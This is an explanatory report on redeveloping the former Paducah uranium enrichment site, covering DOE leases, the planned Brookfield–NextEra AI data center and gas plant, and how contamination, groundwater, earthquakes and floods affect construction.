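This is about 5% of the legal limit of 5,000 millirem a year for workers at the site. But the legal limit allows much more risk than the Superfund program normally accepts. EPA estimates that living with an extra 12 millirem a year for 30 years adds a cancer risk of about 3 in 10,000. A resident is exposed for 252,000 hours in that time, whereas a long-term outdoor worker is exposed for only 37,000 hours, so the equivalent dose for the worker is:

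12 × 252,000 ÷ 37,000 = 81.7 millirem a year

At 251 millirem a year, the added risk would be about 9 in 10,000, nine times the upper end of the Superfund range. That is the risk if the worker spends an entire career at the worst point, so actual risks should be much lower. At two other monitoring points on the parcel, the annual doses for the same working hours would be 173 and 79 millirem.

DOE expects General Matter to reduce the exposure with a radiation protection program that limits time near the cylinders, keeps people farther away and adds shielding. DOE could also move the cylinders. DUF6 conversion may take many more decades, so General Matter cannot count on the yards emptying soon.

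### What the lease requires of General Matter

Under the main terms listed in the data package, General Matter may use the land only for industry, which includes processing and storing uranium. It may not pump groundwater for any use or build anything that would significantly change how the groundwater flows, beyond what its plant requires. It may drill monitoring wells and drain water from excavations. Every year it must confirm in writing that it has followed these rules.

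DOE keeps the right to enter the parcel for cleanup, but it must coordinate with General Matter and avoid materially disrupting the company's operations. The joint policy's model clause is stronger, giving the government and its regulators access on reasonable notice to drill, take samples and build treatment systems. The weaker right probably matters little at Parcel A, where DOE plans no cleanup, but it would matter more on land above a plume, where DOE might need to add wells.

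When the lease ends, General Matter must remove its buildings and equipment unless DOE approves another use. It must restore the soil and ground cover to their condition on the day the lease began, apart from ordinary wear. It must also sow a mix of plants that provides nectar for pollinators throughout the flowering season.

### Parcel 1 and the slower route to ownership

Parcel 1 lies east of Parcel A and has been part of the wildlife area since 1953. The county's industrial development authority and a community reuse group formally asked DOE for the land. McCracken County's top elected official, Craig Clymer, said the process "could take several years," according to West Kentucky Star's *Formal Request made for first land transfer*.

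DOE sent regulators the first version of its environmental survey in November 2024. EPA commented in January 2025, and the agencies discussed changes in February. After an independent check of the land, DOE redrew the parcel's boundary and submitted a revised survey in May. EPA and Kentucky then approved it, according to West Kentucky Star's *Reindustrialization of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant site takes another step*.

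The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) found no evidence that anyone had stored, spilled or dumped hazardous substances on Parcel 1. Some chemicals and radioactive substances were above normal levels, but DOE judged that none required cleanup. It still chose the process for land where hazardous substances may remain, under which the government promises to do any further cleanup.

The deed would limit the land to industrial use and ban groundwater use. These restrictions would be permanent unless someone changed them through a legal process. The deed would also include the cleanup promises, DOE's right of access and an indemnity for the new owner. The new owner would have to acknowledge that it had read the survey and knew of any historic or archaeological features on the land. DOE would keep all its duties under the 1998 cleanup agreement with EPA and Kentucky.

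Those preparations may not lead to a change of ownership. On April 29, 2026, DOE announced plans to lease about 188 acres as "Parcel C," according to its *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)* (2026). Parcel 1 has the same acreage. If the two parcels are the same land, DOE has switched to a lease after declaring the land ready for transfer. The community would then have less control, because DOE would remain the landlord and could choose the tenant.

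DOE has transferred title to larger parcels elsewhere. It gave a 624-acre parcel at Oak Ridge to the city's industrial development board, according to DOE's *DOE Completes Largest Land Transfer Yet in Oak Ridge*. The nuclear fuel company Orano plans to build a $5 billion enrichment plant there.

### Global Laser Enrichment's land next door

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) obtained 665 acres of the wildlife area in a 2024 exchange with the state, according to Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Land Transfer Marks Major Step for McCracken County's Future*. The land borders Parcel A to the south. Because it belonged to Kentucky, GLE did not need a lease or a deed from DOE. DOE had surveyed radiation and photographed the area from the air in 2009, and concluded from the results that nobody needed to inspect it on foot.

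GLE plans to spend $1.76 billion on a plant that would re-enrich DOE's depleted uranium. The plant would use lasers tuned to excite UF6 molecules that contain uranium-235, which makes them easier to separate. GLE aims to raise the depleted uranium to the natural level of 0.711% uranium-235, so that conventional plants can enrich it further for reactor fuel.

Suppose GLE started with depleted uranium at 0.29%, the level in Paducah's later operation, and reduced the leftovers to 0.15%. The share of the uranium that it could recover at the natural level would be:

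(0.29 − 0.15) ÷ (0.711 − 0.15) = 0.25

About a quarter of the uranium would become useful feed, and the rest would remain as waste with even less uranium-235. Older cylinders with more uranium-235 would yield more feed.

Owning the land does not exempt GLE from nuclear licensing, and the NRC accepted its application for review in August 2025. GLE also depends on DOE for the depleted uranium, so its business is still tied to the site.

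## April 2025 to December 2026: how DOE chose the site and what the partners have agreed

On April 7, 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) published a request for information about building AI data centers on its land. The request named 16 possible sites, including Paducah and its former sister plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. DOE was not yet asking for bids. It expected to give developers either a long-term lease or an easement, a right to use land for a particular purpose. DOE wanted the first data centers to start operating by the end of 2027, according to the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board's *Recommendation No. 25-01*.

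The board and more than 20 community organizations supported the idea. The board asked DOE to put data centers and new power plants on the site and to make the site's utilities available to them. It also asked DOE to consider every way of speeding up the cleanup, so that industry could use more of the land, materials and infrastructure.

The board attached a May 5, 2025 letter from Greater Paducah Economic Development, which recruits businesses to the area. Greg Grissom signed it as the group's chair. The partners' 2026 announcement also names him as head of Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative, which would sell the campus its electricity. An early advocate of the project therefore now leads one of the companies in it, though utility managers often sit on local development boards. Neither the letter nor the recommendation gives figures for the land, water or power that a data center would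 need. They are evidence that local institutions liked the general idea more than a year before the partners published a plan.

On July 24, 2025, DOE narrowed the list to four sites, where it planned to work with "private sector partners," as reported in WKMS's *Former Paducah uranium enrichment plant among DOE sites tabbed for AI* (2025). Each site then held its own competition. Perkins Coie gives the dates and the land on offer:

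| Site | Competition opened | Offers due | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 9, 2025 | November 7, 2025 | 44,000 acres |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | About 245 acres |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025 | More than 3,100 acres, of which DOE expected to lease 250 to 450 |
| Paducah | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About 785 acres |

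### What the Request for Offer required

DOE announced the Paducah competition, called a Request for Offer, on November 4. The winner would pay for the whole project, build and run it, dismantle it at the end, and arrange its own grid connection, according to DOE's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025).

DOE offered the land "as is, where is." It did not promise to level the ground, bring in utilities or obtain permits, so bidders had to allow for those costs and delays. DOE would generally still clean up old contamination, but a developer that found the ground harder to build on than expected could not ask DOE for better land or a refund. The law firm Perkins Coie doubted whether developers would find the lease terms commercially acceptable and expected complex negotiations.

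DOE said it would judge offers on whether the technology was ready, whether the bidder could pay for it, and how the bidder planned to handle regulation and permitting. An automated summary of the documents for DOE's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* lists four equally weighted criteria: the project's chance of success, the bidder's experience, its budget and financing, and its plans for regulation and siting. According to the same summary, bidders had to be majority American-owned, and DOE would check them separately for foreign influence. DOE did not intend to provide funding, though it would sell services at the site. The automated summary can contain mistakes, but these points are consistent with DOE's announcement.

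Companies could propose a data center and power plant together, a combined project built in phases, or a power plant alone. DOE wanted an "aggressive, yet achievable" schedule. For the data center, it expected 6 to 18 months of development, one or two years of construction and at least 10 years of operation.

The acreage varies among DOE's own documents. Holly Akers, an environmental specialist at DOE, told a National Academies audience in December 2025 that up to 700 acres were available. Her slides, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025), do not explain why this differs from 785. The larger figure is more reliable because it comes from the Request for Offer and DOE used it again in 2026 when it reviewed the lease. The 785 acres are in the western part of the site and make up 22% of it. Much of that land is in the wildlife area, according to *Paducah data center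 solicitation issued by DOE* (Barber, 2025).

### DOE's interest in nuclear power, and the choice of gas

Akers described three phases of development that would include AI data centers and advanced nuclear power. DOE also encouraged nuclear proposals in the Request for Offer. Barber reported that DOE was particularly interested in small modular reactors, which companies would build largely in factories, and in even smaller microreactors. DOE also invited proposals for enhanced geothermal systems, which extract heat by circulating water through deep rock. According to the automated summary, DOE would look favorably on projects that combined AI with new nuclear power.

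ExchangeMonitor's *Paducah data center presentation attracts big crowd* (2026) reported that more than 100 people and companies took part in DOE's information day on December 18. They included the reactor developer Kairos Power, the nuclear manufacturer BWXT, and three members of the eventual winning group: NextEra, Big Rivers and Paducah Power System. Brookfield is not among the 16 names ExchangeMonitor listed, but the list was partial.

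The plan DOE selected relies on natural gas for power. DOE did not explain this choice when it announced the winners. The schedule is a likely reason, because a developer that wants a data center running within about three years can't wait for a new type of reactor. Perkins Coie had warned that new nuclear plants would take far longer to build than the data centers they were meant to supply. The selection criteria also favored mature technology and a clear permitting path, which gave gas an advantage. The partners say they might add "advanced energy technologies" later, but they have not proposed a reactor.

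### Who would do what

Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the selection at the site on July 29, 2026. The companies had formed their group to compete for the site, according to the Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and each has a separate role:

- **Brookfield** would lease the land, then finance, build and operate the data center.
- **NextEra Energy**, through its subsidiary NextEra Energy Resources, would build and own the gas-fired power station and the batteries. It would also upgrade transmission lines.
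- **Big Rivers Electric Corporation**, a nonprofit cooperative that generates and transmits electricity in western Kentucky, would provide the power wholesale.
- **Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative**, one of the three local cooperatives that own Big Rivers, would sell the power to the campus.
- **Paducah Power System**, the city's utility, is a "community supporter." The partners have not given it any part in building or supplying the campus.

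The two cooperatives are small compared with their proposed customer. Big Rivers has 1,114 MW of capacity, including power it buys under contract, while the campus could draw 1,800 MW. Jackson Purchase has about 23,000 members. This is one reason the Kentucky Public Service Commission, which regulates both cooperatives, has to approve the power agreement.

A project summary from the Paducah American Energy Hub gives the size and earliest operating date of each part:

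| Part | Land | Capacity | Earliest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 600 acres | Up to 1,800 MW of demand | 2028 |
| Gas-fired power station | 200 acres | Up to 2,000 MW | 2032 |
| Batteries | 300 acres | 2,600 MW | 2028 |

A little over 1.2 GW of the campus's 1.8 GW would reach the computers. Most of the rest would presumably go to cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. West Kentucky Star reported that the gas-fired station would be the largest in Kentucky.

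NextEra Energy describes the power supply as "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources." That figure adds the gas-fired plant's 2 GW to the batteries' 2.6 GW, but batteries only store electricity, so the project would have at most 2 GW of new generation. The partners have not said how many hours the batteries could sustain 2.6 GW.

### Where it would all go

The three parts need 1,100 acres in total, but the parcel DOE offered has only 785. If the data center takes 600 of those, 185 remain, slightly less than the gas-fired station needs. Unless the partners shrink the plan or DOE offers more land, at least 315 acres will have to come from somewhere else.

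The partners expect to put the power station and batteries near the site, but had not chosen locations when they published their FAQ in July. The acreages are for whole properties, and the buildings and equipment would cover only part of each, so the sites could be somewhat smaller.

Brookfield and DOE have given different figures for the amount of leased land. A Brookfield spokesperson said the company would lease about 600 acres, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026). A week after the announcement, DOE's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) put "the development" on about 785 acres of leased land. DOE may have been describing the whole parcel it intends to lease, with Brookfield taking most of it and NextEra possibly using the rest. Neither DOE nor the partners have published a map that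 would settle this.

If NextEra builds on DOE land, DOE will be its landlord and will be responsible for old contamination. If NextEra builds on private land, it will have to buy or lease the site from someone else, and DOE's review of the Paducah lease will not cover that site.

### 2028, 2031 or 2032?

On July 29, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gave 2031 as the expected end of construction. The partners' announcement that day gave 2032, as does NextEra Energy Resources' project page, *Paducah American Energy Hub*.

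The later date, 2032, is safer to use because it comes from the companies that would do the building. The two dates may describe different milestones, since builders might finish most of the work late in 2031 and the gas-fired station might then need several months of testing before starting commercial operation in 2032. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the partners say that the campus itself will be "fully constructed in 2032."

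The first part of the data center could open in 2028, missing DOE's original goal of starting operations by the end of 2027. That is about as fast as the Request for Offer allowed, since six months of development and a year of construction, starting in July 2026, would end in January 2028. The slowest schedule DOE described would end in January 2030, but the partners plan to build the campus in stages and would still be adding to it after that.

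The dates also leave a gap of up to four years between the first computers and the gas-fired station. NextEra says it will add power in stages to match the campus's growing demand. The project summary lists only batteries as new supply before 2032, and they would have to be charged from another source. The first stages of the campus will therefore depend on other power plants unless NextEra can start part of the gas-fired station early.

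### What the $100 billion would pay for

A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that 30% of the money (about $30 billion) would go toward building the data center and its power supply. The other 70% (about $70 billion) would buy servers, chips, routers and other equipment.

The $30 billion for construction alone would be 17 times the cost of Global Laser Enrichment's planned $1.76 billion plant, which was described earlier in 2026 as the largest private investment in western Kentucky. But most of the $100 billion total would go to the companies that make computers and chips, so predictions of the county's gain based on that total may be too high.

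NextEra Energy Resources says the $100 billion is an estimate for the first 20 years of the project and that all its figures may change. Operators normally replace servers long before they are 20 years old, but the partners have not said whether the $70 billion includes replacements. If it includes one complete replacement at the same price, the first set of equipment would cost $35 billion. If it includes none, the full $70 billion would go into the data center as it opens.

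It is also unclear who would buy the equipment. Brookfield says it will finance the data center, but companies that rent space in data centers often bring their own servers. If tenants do that at Paducah, much of the $70 billion would come from them, and Brookfield could not guarantee it before signing them.

At the event in Paducah, Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the $100 billion "the first phase" of the company's plans in western Kentucky, which implies that more would follow. In the partners' written announcement, he called the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure," which could mean that Paducah would get only part of the money. The rest of the announcement assigns the whole amount to Paducah, as does DOE, which says "more than $100 billion." Brookfield most likely hopes to spend about that much there, but the figure is an estimate of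 future spending, and no one has published a contract that commits Brookfield to it.

DOE and the partners describe the money as private. Andy Barr, the Republican congressman who lobbied DOE for the project, thanked Wright for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." Barr did not say what the commitment was, and he may have meant only the land. Perkins Coie noted that DOE has promoted its loan programs as a possible way to finance this kind of project, but neither DOE nor the partners have announced a loan for Paducah.

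### What remains to be signed

DOE has chosen its partners but has not yet leased them the land. According to the partners' announcement, the project is "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation," so the companies and DOE still have to write and sign the binding contracts. Until then, either side could probably withdraw with little consequence.

Some later descriptions make the deal sound more advanced. In August, DOE described the $100 billion as an investment "on leased land," but its formal documents are worded more cautiously. On May 4, 2026, DOE wrote in its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) that it "plans to lease" the 785 acres. By contrast, DOE wrote in *CX-271063* (2026) that it "has executed a lease agreement" for General Matter's enrichment project.

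DOE completed its environmental review of the lease itself with the May form, 12 weeks before the public learned who the tenant would be or what it would build. DOE had already received the offers, so its staff may have known. The reviews of the data center and power station are still to come.

The latest DOE statement on the project that has come to light is the U.S. Department of Energy's *$100B Paducah Investment to Create Energy Infrastructure, 8,600 Jobs* (2026), which introduces a video and is dated August 25. It repeats the July figures and mentions no lease. No report of a signed lease or a filing with the Public Service Commission had surfaced by early December 2026, though a filing could have attracted little attention. The main steps stood as follows:

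| Step | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Choice of partners | Announced July 29, 2026 |
| DOE's environmental review of the lease | Completed May 4, 2026 |
| Lease of DOE land | No signing announced |
| Binding agreements among the partners | Still to be negotiated in July 2026 |
| Power agreement | Needs approval from the Public Service Commission |
| Locations of the power station and batteries | Not chosen in July 2026 |
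| Companies that would use the computers | None named |

The length of the lease will be one of the hardest terms to settle. DOE plans to use the Hall Amendment, which limits leases to 10 years. A lease signed in 2026 would therefore need renewing by 2036, four years after the gas-fired station is due to open, but the partners estimate their spending over 20 years. Brookfield and its lenders will want strong assurance that DOE will renew the lease, while DOE needs to keep enough access to the land to finish a cleanup that may last until 2065.

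The partners also have not named a tenant, which is at least as important. They expect the campus to serve "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies." Brookfield may already have a tenant, since developers often negotiate in private. Without one, Brookfield would be building one of the country's largest data centers in the hope that someone would rent it, and lenders would probably charge more for that risk or refuse to take it.

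The Paducah power agreement has a recent precedent. In August 2026 the Public Service Commission approved a contract between Big Rivers and TeraWulf, which plans a very large data center at a closed aluminum smelter in Hancock County, Kentucky. The commission found that the contract had "adequate protections" for other customers and divided the financial risks appropriately, News From The States reported. The commission will still have to judge the Paducah contract separately, including a new power station that the TeraWulf approval did not cover.

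### Portsmouth and Savannah River

DOE is trying the same approach at other former nuclear weapons sites. In March 2026, four months before the Paducah announcement, it announced a similar data center and power project at Portsmouth, and it said that the Paducah partnership built on that model. Portsmouth got its project although it was not among the four sites that DOE had selected from its list of 16 in July 2025. It is also the site most physically similar to Paducah, as another gaseous diffusion plant, though its cleanup is further along. At Savannah River, which was one of the four, DOE chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026 to develop a data center and power plant. Amentum had also attended the Paducah information day. DOE described this decision more cautiously than the one at Paducah. In the Associated Press's words, it had picked Amentum "to negotiate a lease," the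 same stage that Brookfield had reached.

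## What contamination and earthquakes mean for building the campus

The campus could sit on clean woodland, an old explosives works or the edge of a TCE plume, depending on where Brookfield builds. No map found so far shows the campus boundary. When the U.S. Department of Energy reviewed the lease in May 2026, it called the 785 acres Leasing Parcel B and gave their location only as McCracken County.

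### Where the campus would stand

Other documents narrow down the location. According to the automated summary of the U.S. Department of Energy's Request for Offer, the parcel is in the western part of the site, and the aim is to reindustrialize the former Kentucky Ordnance Works, the Army's wartime TNT plant. In its evidence for leasing Parcel A, the Department of Energy also placed the TNT process areas west of the enrichment plant's industrial core. The land on the western side of Hobbs Road, the plant's access road, is mostly forest. It used to belong to the wildlife area and is now meant for industry, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Assessment for General Matter’s Site Preparation and Licensing Activities* (2026).

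The campus would therefore probably occupy woods and old TNT works outside the fence, and not the ground under the process buildings. The parcel is larger than the whole 615-acre core, so at least 170 acres of it must lie outside. If it is where these descriptions suggest, it compares with the known hazards roughly as follows:

| Hazard | Likely position relative to the campus |
|---|---|
| Process buildings and C-400 | Inside the fence, to the east |
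| Northwest Plume | Could pass under the northern or eastern part |
| Plume southwest of the plant | Could reach the eastern edge |
| Burial grounds and closed landfills | Mostly in or near the core, but unclear for any outside the fence |
| TNT works | Probably on the parcel |
| Bayou Creek and its sediment | Beside the parcel or running through it |

A leasing data package for Parcel B, like the one for Parcel A, would settle the question. The Parcel A package maps the boundary, plumes, wetlands and sampling points, and lists old waste sites on or next to the land. DOE has to give EPA similar evidence before it can lease Parcel B, but no Parcel B package had become public by early December 2026.

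The results from Parcel A are a poor substitute for results from the western land, because Parcel A lies south of the gravel aquifer that carries the plumes, while the western land may extend over it.

### Digging up old waste

Builders on the site of the old TNT works would be more likely to find explosives residues than uranium. At such plants, spills and the water used to wash newly made TNT commonly left TNT and related compounds in the soil and drains. Several of these compounds are toxic, and some may cause cancer. Solid TNT in a forgotten drain could also explode if an excavator struck it.

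There could be uranium as well. Trucks from the enrichment plant took rubble, some of it radioactive, to land that is now part of the wildlife area, and the creeks carried the plant's wastewater.

Fallout from the plant's stacks is less of a concern. If the entire airborne release of about 60,000 kilograms of uranium had settled evenly over the site and mixed into the top foot of soil, it would have added about 3 picocuries of uranium-238 per gram to the normal 1.2. Places near the stacks would have received more, but much of the uranium must have blown off the site. The wind comes most often from the south and southwest, and would have carried the uranium away from the western land.

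Routine sampling could easily miss a small dump. DOE relied on about 15 surface samples for the 100 acres of Parcel A. At the same density, the 600-acre campus would have 90. If DOE chose the sampling points at random, the chance that at least one would land in a contaminated patch of a quarter of an acre would be:

1 − (1 − 0.25 ÷ 600)⁹⁰ = 3.7%

Old plans and photographs are a better guide to where to search than random samples. DOE has a 1943 aerial photograph of the property, taken when the TNT plant was running. Surveyors could use it to find where the buildings and drains were, then search those places with metal detectors and trial pits before heavy machinery arrives.

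Excavation workers face the greatest risk from contaminated soil because they breathe the dust and swallow traces of soil from their hands. DOE's risk method assesses them separately from long-term indoor and outdoor workers. Watering the soil, monitoring the air and providing washing facilities would reduce their exposure. Permanent staff would have little contact with the soil underneath once buildings, pavement or clean soil cover the ground.

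Builders could complicate the cleanup by spreading contamination. They level land by cutting into high ground and using the soil to fill low ground. Stripping one foot from 600 acres would produce 968,000 cubic yards of soil. If contaminated soil went into the fill, DOE might later have to look for it under a data hall. The best protection is to test suspect soil before moving it and to stop work when something unexpected turns up.

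Liability for contamination from the TNT works is also unclear. DOE generally pays for contamination that predates a lease. But the indemnity it planned to offer the new owner of Parcel 1 covers harm from "prior DOE activities," and the Army's contractors left the site before DOE's predecessor acquired it. Brookfield would be wise to ask for wording that also covers the Army's waste.

### Water in foundations and vapor in buildings

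The gravel aquifer is about 40 feet down, so ordinary foundations would not reach it, but excavations could still fill with water from the clay and silt above. Poorly drained soils cover more than three-quarters of Parcel A, and the western land may be similar. Builders would have to pump the water out and test it before releasing it into a creek.

Even slightly contaminated water can be a large disposal problem. Suppose the builders pump out groundwater containing 100 micrograms of TCE per liter, at 50 gallons a minute for 90 days. They would bring up 6.5 million gallons of water containing less than half a gallon of TCE. That concentration is 20 times the drinking-water limit, so they would probably have to treat all of the water with activated carbon or air stripping. Workers in a deep trench would also need air monitoring, because TCE vapor can collect there.

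TCE could reach people who later work on the campus mainly as vapor. The vapor enters buildings through cracks and cable ducts, especially when the air pressure indoors is slightly lower than in the soil.

A rough screening calculation shows how much the location matters. At 77 degrees Fahrenheit, air in contact with contaminated water holds about 0.4 times as much TCE per liter as the water does. EPA's usual starting assumption is that the vapor becomes a thousand times weaker on its way into a building. The concentration indoors is then:

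Indoor air (micrograms per cubic meter) = 0.4 × concentration in groundwater (micrograms per liter)

The factors of a thousand cancel because a cubic meter contains 1,000 liters. Groundwater at the legal limit of 5 micrograms per liter would therefore give 2 micrograms per cubic meter of air, slightly below the level of about 3 at which EPA would look more closely at a workplace. Groundwater at 1,000 micrograms per liter would give 400. Actual levels above the main plumes should be much lower, because the plumes are deep and have clay above them. Shallow contamination near a source is more worrying.

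Builders can keep the vapor out of a new building fairly cheaply by putting a gas-tight membrane under the floor, with pipes below it to vent the vapor outdoors. Data halls have few people in them, and operators often keep the air pressure inside slightly high to keep out dust, which also keeps out vapor. Offices and guardrooms would need more attention.

### How construction could move a plume

Groundwater flows from where its level is high to where it is low. Pumping lowers the level around a well and draws groundwater toward it. DOE uses this effect to contain the plumes, but a builder's pump could unintentionally draw contaminated groundwater toward itself.

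The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency has already raised this danger at Portsmouth, Paducah's sister site, warning that pumping near the planned data center there could draw the old plant's TCE plumes off the federal land (Salley, 2026, *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*).

The width of aquifer that a steady pump eventually draws from is:

Width = pumping rate ÷ (permeability × thickness × slope of the water level)

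To illustrate with round numbers rather than measurements, suppose the gravel is 30 feet thick, its permeability is 500 feet a day and the water level falls 1 foot for every 2,000 feet of distance. A pump drawing 50 gallons a minute, or 9,600 cubic feet a day, from the gravel would capture the groundwater flowing through a strip about 1,300 feet wide. Shallow pumping in clay for a few weeks should have far less effect, because clay yields little water.

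The gas-fired power station could pose a bigger risk than the campus's foundations. When the Paducah American Energy Hub published its FAQ, NextEra had not chosen a location and was still studying where to get the station's water. If the station used wells near the site, they could pump groundwater for decades, which using river water would avoid.

Leaks have the opposite effect, raising the water level and pushing a plume away. They can also wash contamination down from the soil. The partners expect the data center and power station to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day. If 1% of that leaked underground, the leak would be about 35 gallons a minute, perhaps all in one place. Meters at both ends of a pipe would reveal a large leak, and builders could route water mains away from known sources of contamination.

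Paving could affect the largest area. The site gets about 50 inches of rain a year, most of which evaporates, feeds plants or runs into creeks. Suppose 6 inches normally reach the aquifer. Sealing all 600 acres would then remove:

600 acres × 43,560 square feet × 0.5 feet × 7.48 gallons = 98 million gallons a year

That is 186 gallons a minute. DOE's two wells in the Northwest Plume pumped 52.5 million gallons in the second half of 2025, or about 198 gallons a minute. In this example, paving the whole campus would deprive the aquifer of almost as much water as those wells remove.

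The effect is proportional to the amount of rain that gets through, which varies with soil and plant cover, and to the area that Brookfield seals:

| Rain reaching the aquifer each year | Loss if Brookfield seals 600 acres (gallons a minute) | Loss if it seals 300 acres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 93 | 47 |
| 6 inches | 186 | 93 |
| 9 inches | 279 | 140 |

The lower figures are more realistic because buildings and pavement would cover only part of the property. The loss would also be spread over hundreds of acres, so it would not pull water sharply toward one point as a well does. But it would be permanent, and a lower water level under the western land could draw a neighboring plume toward that land. DOE could test this by running its groundwater model with and without the campus.

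Paving over contaminated soil keeps rain from carrying chemicals deeper. An unlined stormwater pond helps replace the groundwater lost when paving blocks rain, but it concentrates that water in one place, so Brookfield would want such ponds well away from plumes and buried waste.

The wording of the lease could decide whether any of this is allowed. The deed the Department of Energy drafted for Parcel 1 bars the owner from altering the groundwater's hydrology "in any way." Read literally, that would rule out a large paved campus. The Parcel A lease is more practical and permits the changes the tenant's plant needs. For the campus, DOE could set measurable limits, such as how far the water level may change at a given well.

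DOE also needs access to those wells. According to Salley, DOE told the developer at Portsmouth in November 2026 that six of DOE's groundwater wells and its air monitors were now on the developer's land, and that it needed permission to keep them there. DOE could avoid this at Paducah by reserving mapped strips for wells and access roads before it signs the lease. Drilling new wells need not disturb the staff. DOE estimates that people cannot feel a drill rig's vibration more than about 150 feet away, though sensitive equipment might need a greater distance.

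### Earthquakes and soft ground

The site is near the New Madrid Seismic Zone, named for a Missouri town about 50 miles to the southwest. A series of very large earthquakes struck there in the winter of 1811–12. The US Geological Survey has estimated a 7% to 10% chance of similar earthquakes in 50 years, and a 25% to 40% chance of one of at least magnitude 6. If the risk is constant over time, the chance during the campus's first 20 years is 3% to 4% for earthquakes like those of 1811–12, and 11% to 18% for one of at least magnitude 6.

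Engineers design for a level of shaking, whichever earthquake causes it. American building codes generally start with shaking so strong that there is only about a 2% chance of anything stronger in 50 years. They adjust this for the local soil and use two-thirds of the result:

Design acceleration = ⅔ × acceleration on rock × soil factor

As a hypothetical example, if the acceleration on rock were equal to gravity and the soil increased it by 20%, the design value would be two-thirds of 1.2 times gravity, or 0.8 times gravity. The partners have published no design values for the campus, and they will need borings to choose the soil factor.

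A building that meets the code should not collapse in an earthquake, but it may be unusable afterward. Brookfield's customers will expect more, so the company will probably have to anchor the computer racks, fit flexible pipe joints and keep spare transformers. These measures add cost, but builders in earthquake-prone areas use them routinely.

The soil may be a harder problem than the buildings. The Department of Energy identified two dangers from the area's thick river sediments: they can amplify shaking, and they can liquefy. In wet, loose sand, the grains carry weight by pressing against one another. Shaking makes them pack together, which squeezes the water between them and raises its pressure. The force still holding the grains together is:

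Pressure between grains = weight of soil above − water pressure

If the water table is 5 feet below ground and the soil weighs 120 pounds per cubic foot, the soil above a point 20 feet down presses on it with 2,400 pounds per square foot. Water pressure supports 936 pounds of that, and the soil grains carry the remaining 1,464. If shaking raises the water pressure by 1,464 pounds per square foot, sand at that depth loses its strength and flows like a heavy liquid. Buildings can then tilt, and buried pipes can break or float upward.

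DOE expects General Matter to stabilize the ground on Parcel A and lists several possible methods. If Brookfield needs them too, it will have to consider what each does to groundwater:

| Method | How it strengthens the ground | Possible effect on groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Vibro-compaction | A vibrating probe packs loose soil | Slower flow through the denser soil |
| Stone columns | Columns of gravel let water pressure escape | A new path for contamination to move downward |
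| Deep soil mixing or grouting | Cement binds the soil | Blocked or diverted shallow flow |
| Microbial treatment | Bacteria make gas bubbles or mineral cement | Slower flow and some change in water chemistry |

Stone columns can improve earthquake safety, but they could also spread contamination. They work because water moves through them easily, while the clay above the gravel aquifer helps protect it by slowing water down. A column that went through this clay under contaminated soil could carry TCE straight into the aquifer. Deep foundation piles can cause a similar problem if water leaks down their sides. Cement mixing would usually be safer near a plume or an old waste site.

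An earthquake would also affect the cleanup and the enrichment companies. It could stop the groundwater pumps or damage cylinders of UF6, which General Matter plans to stack up to three high.

### Floods

The Department of Energy, citing federal flood maps, puts the risk of flooding on Parcel A at less than 1% a year. The plant's core stands on a low divide between two creeks, so the higher ground nearby should be fairly safe too. The campus may include lower land along Bayou Creek. Land with a 1% annual risk has an 18% chance of flooding at least once in 20 years, so Brookfield would want its data halls and electrical equipment above the height such a flood would reach.

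The campus could also worsen flooding downstream. One inch of rain on 600 acres is 16 million gallons. If most of it ran off pavement into Bayou Creek at once, the flow could scour contaminated sediment from the creek bed and carry it toward the Ohio River. Detention ponds can hold the water and release it slowly.

Brookfield could need more permits because of wetlands. General Matter's project will destroy about 10.5 acres of wetlands, but the US Army Corps of Engineers decided that the project did not need a federal permit because those wetlands are outside its jurisdiction. The Corps may decide differently about wetlands connected to Bayou Creek.

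### Sharing the site until 2065

The first part of the campus could open in 2028, and DOE expects construction to end in 2031. DOE could be demolishing process buildings by then, and its reserve schedule puts final work at C-400 in 2031 to 2037. General Matter expects six months of preparatory construction and then about two years to build its enrichment plant. The current cleanup plan, the Department of Energy's *Paducah Site Management Plan FY 2026* (2025), predates the choice of Brookfield by seven months. DOE revises that plan every year, so the next version would be a good place to coordinate the schedules.

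Road traffic is likely to be the first problem that construction and cleanup share. The project would create about 8,000 construction jobs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, while the cleanup employs about 1,400 people. If all 8,000 builders worked at once and traveled 1.2 to a vehicle, they would arrive in about 6,700 vehicles. A traffic lane carries roughly 1,800 vehicles an hour, so they would take almost four hours to enter through a single lane. The actual peak may be lower because the jobs will not all exist at the same time. Even so, the builders would need staggered shifts and separate entrances to avoid the trucks carrying demolition debris.

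Separate entrances would help with security too. DOE admitted only US citizens with government identification to the tour at its December 2025 information day. Similar checks on thousands of construction workers would be slow. A campus outside the fence, with its own gates, would largely avoid them.

The site has less free space than its size suggests. Parcels A, B and C cover 1,073 acres, or 30% of it, and the fenced core covers another 615. About 1,870 acres remain, some of it crossed by creeks or above plumes of contaminated groundwater. DOE may need part of that land for a permanent disposal cell, and NextEra needs 500 acres somewhere for its power station and batteries. If DOE leases the best land before it decides on the cell, it could have fewer good places for the debris.

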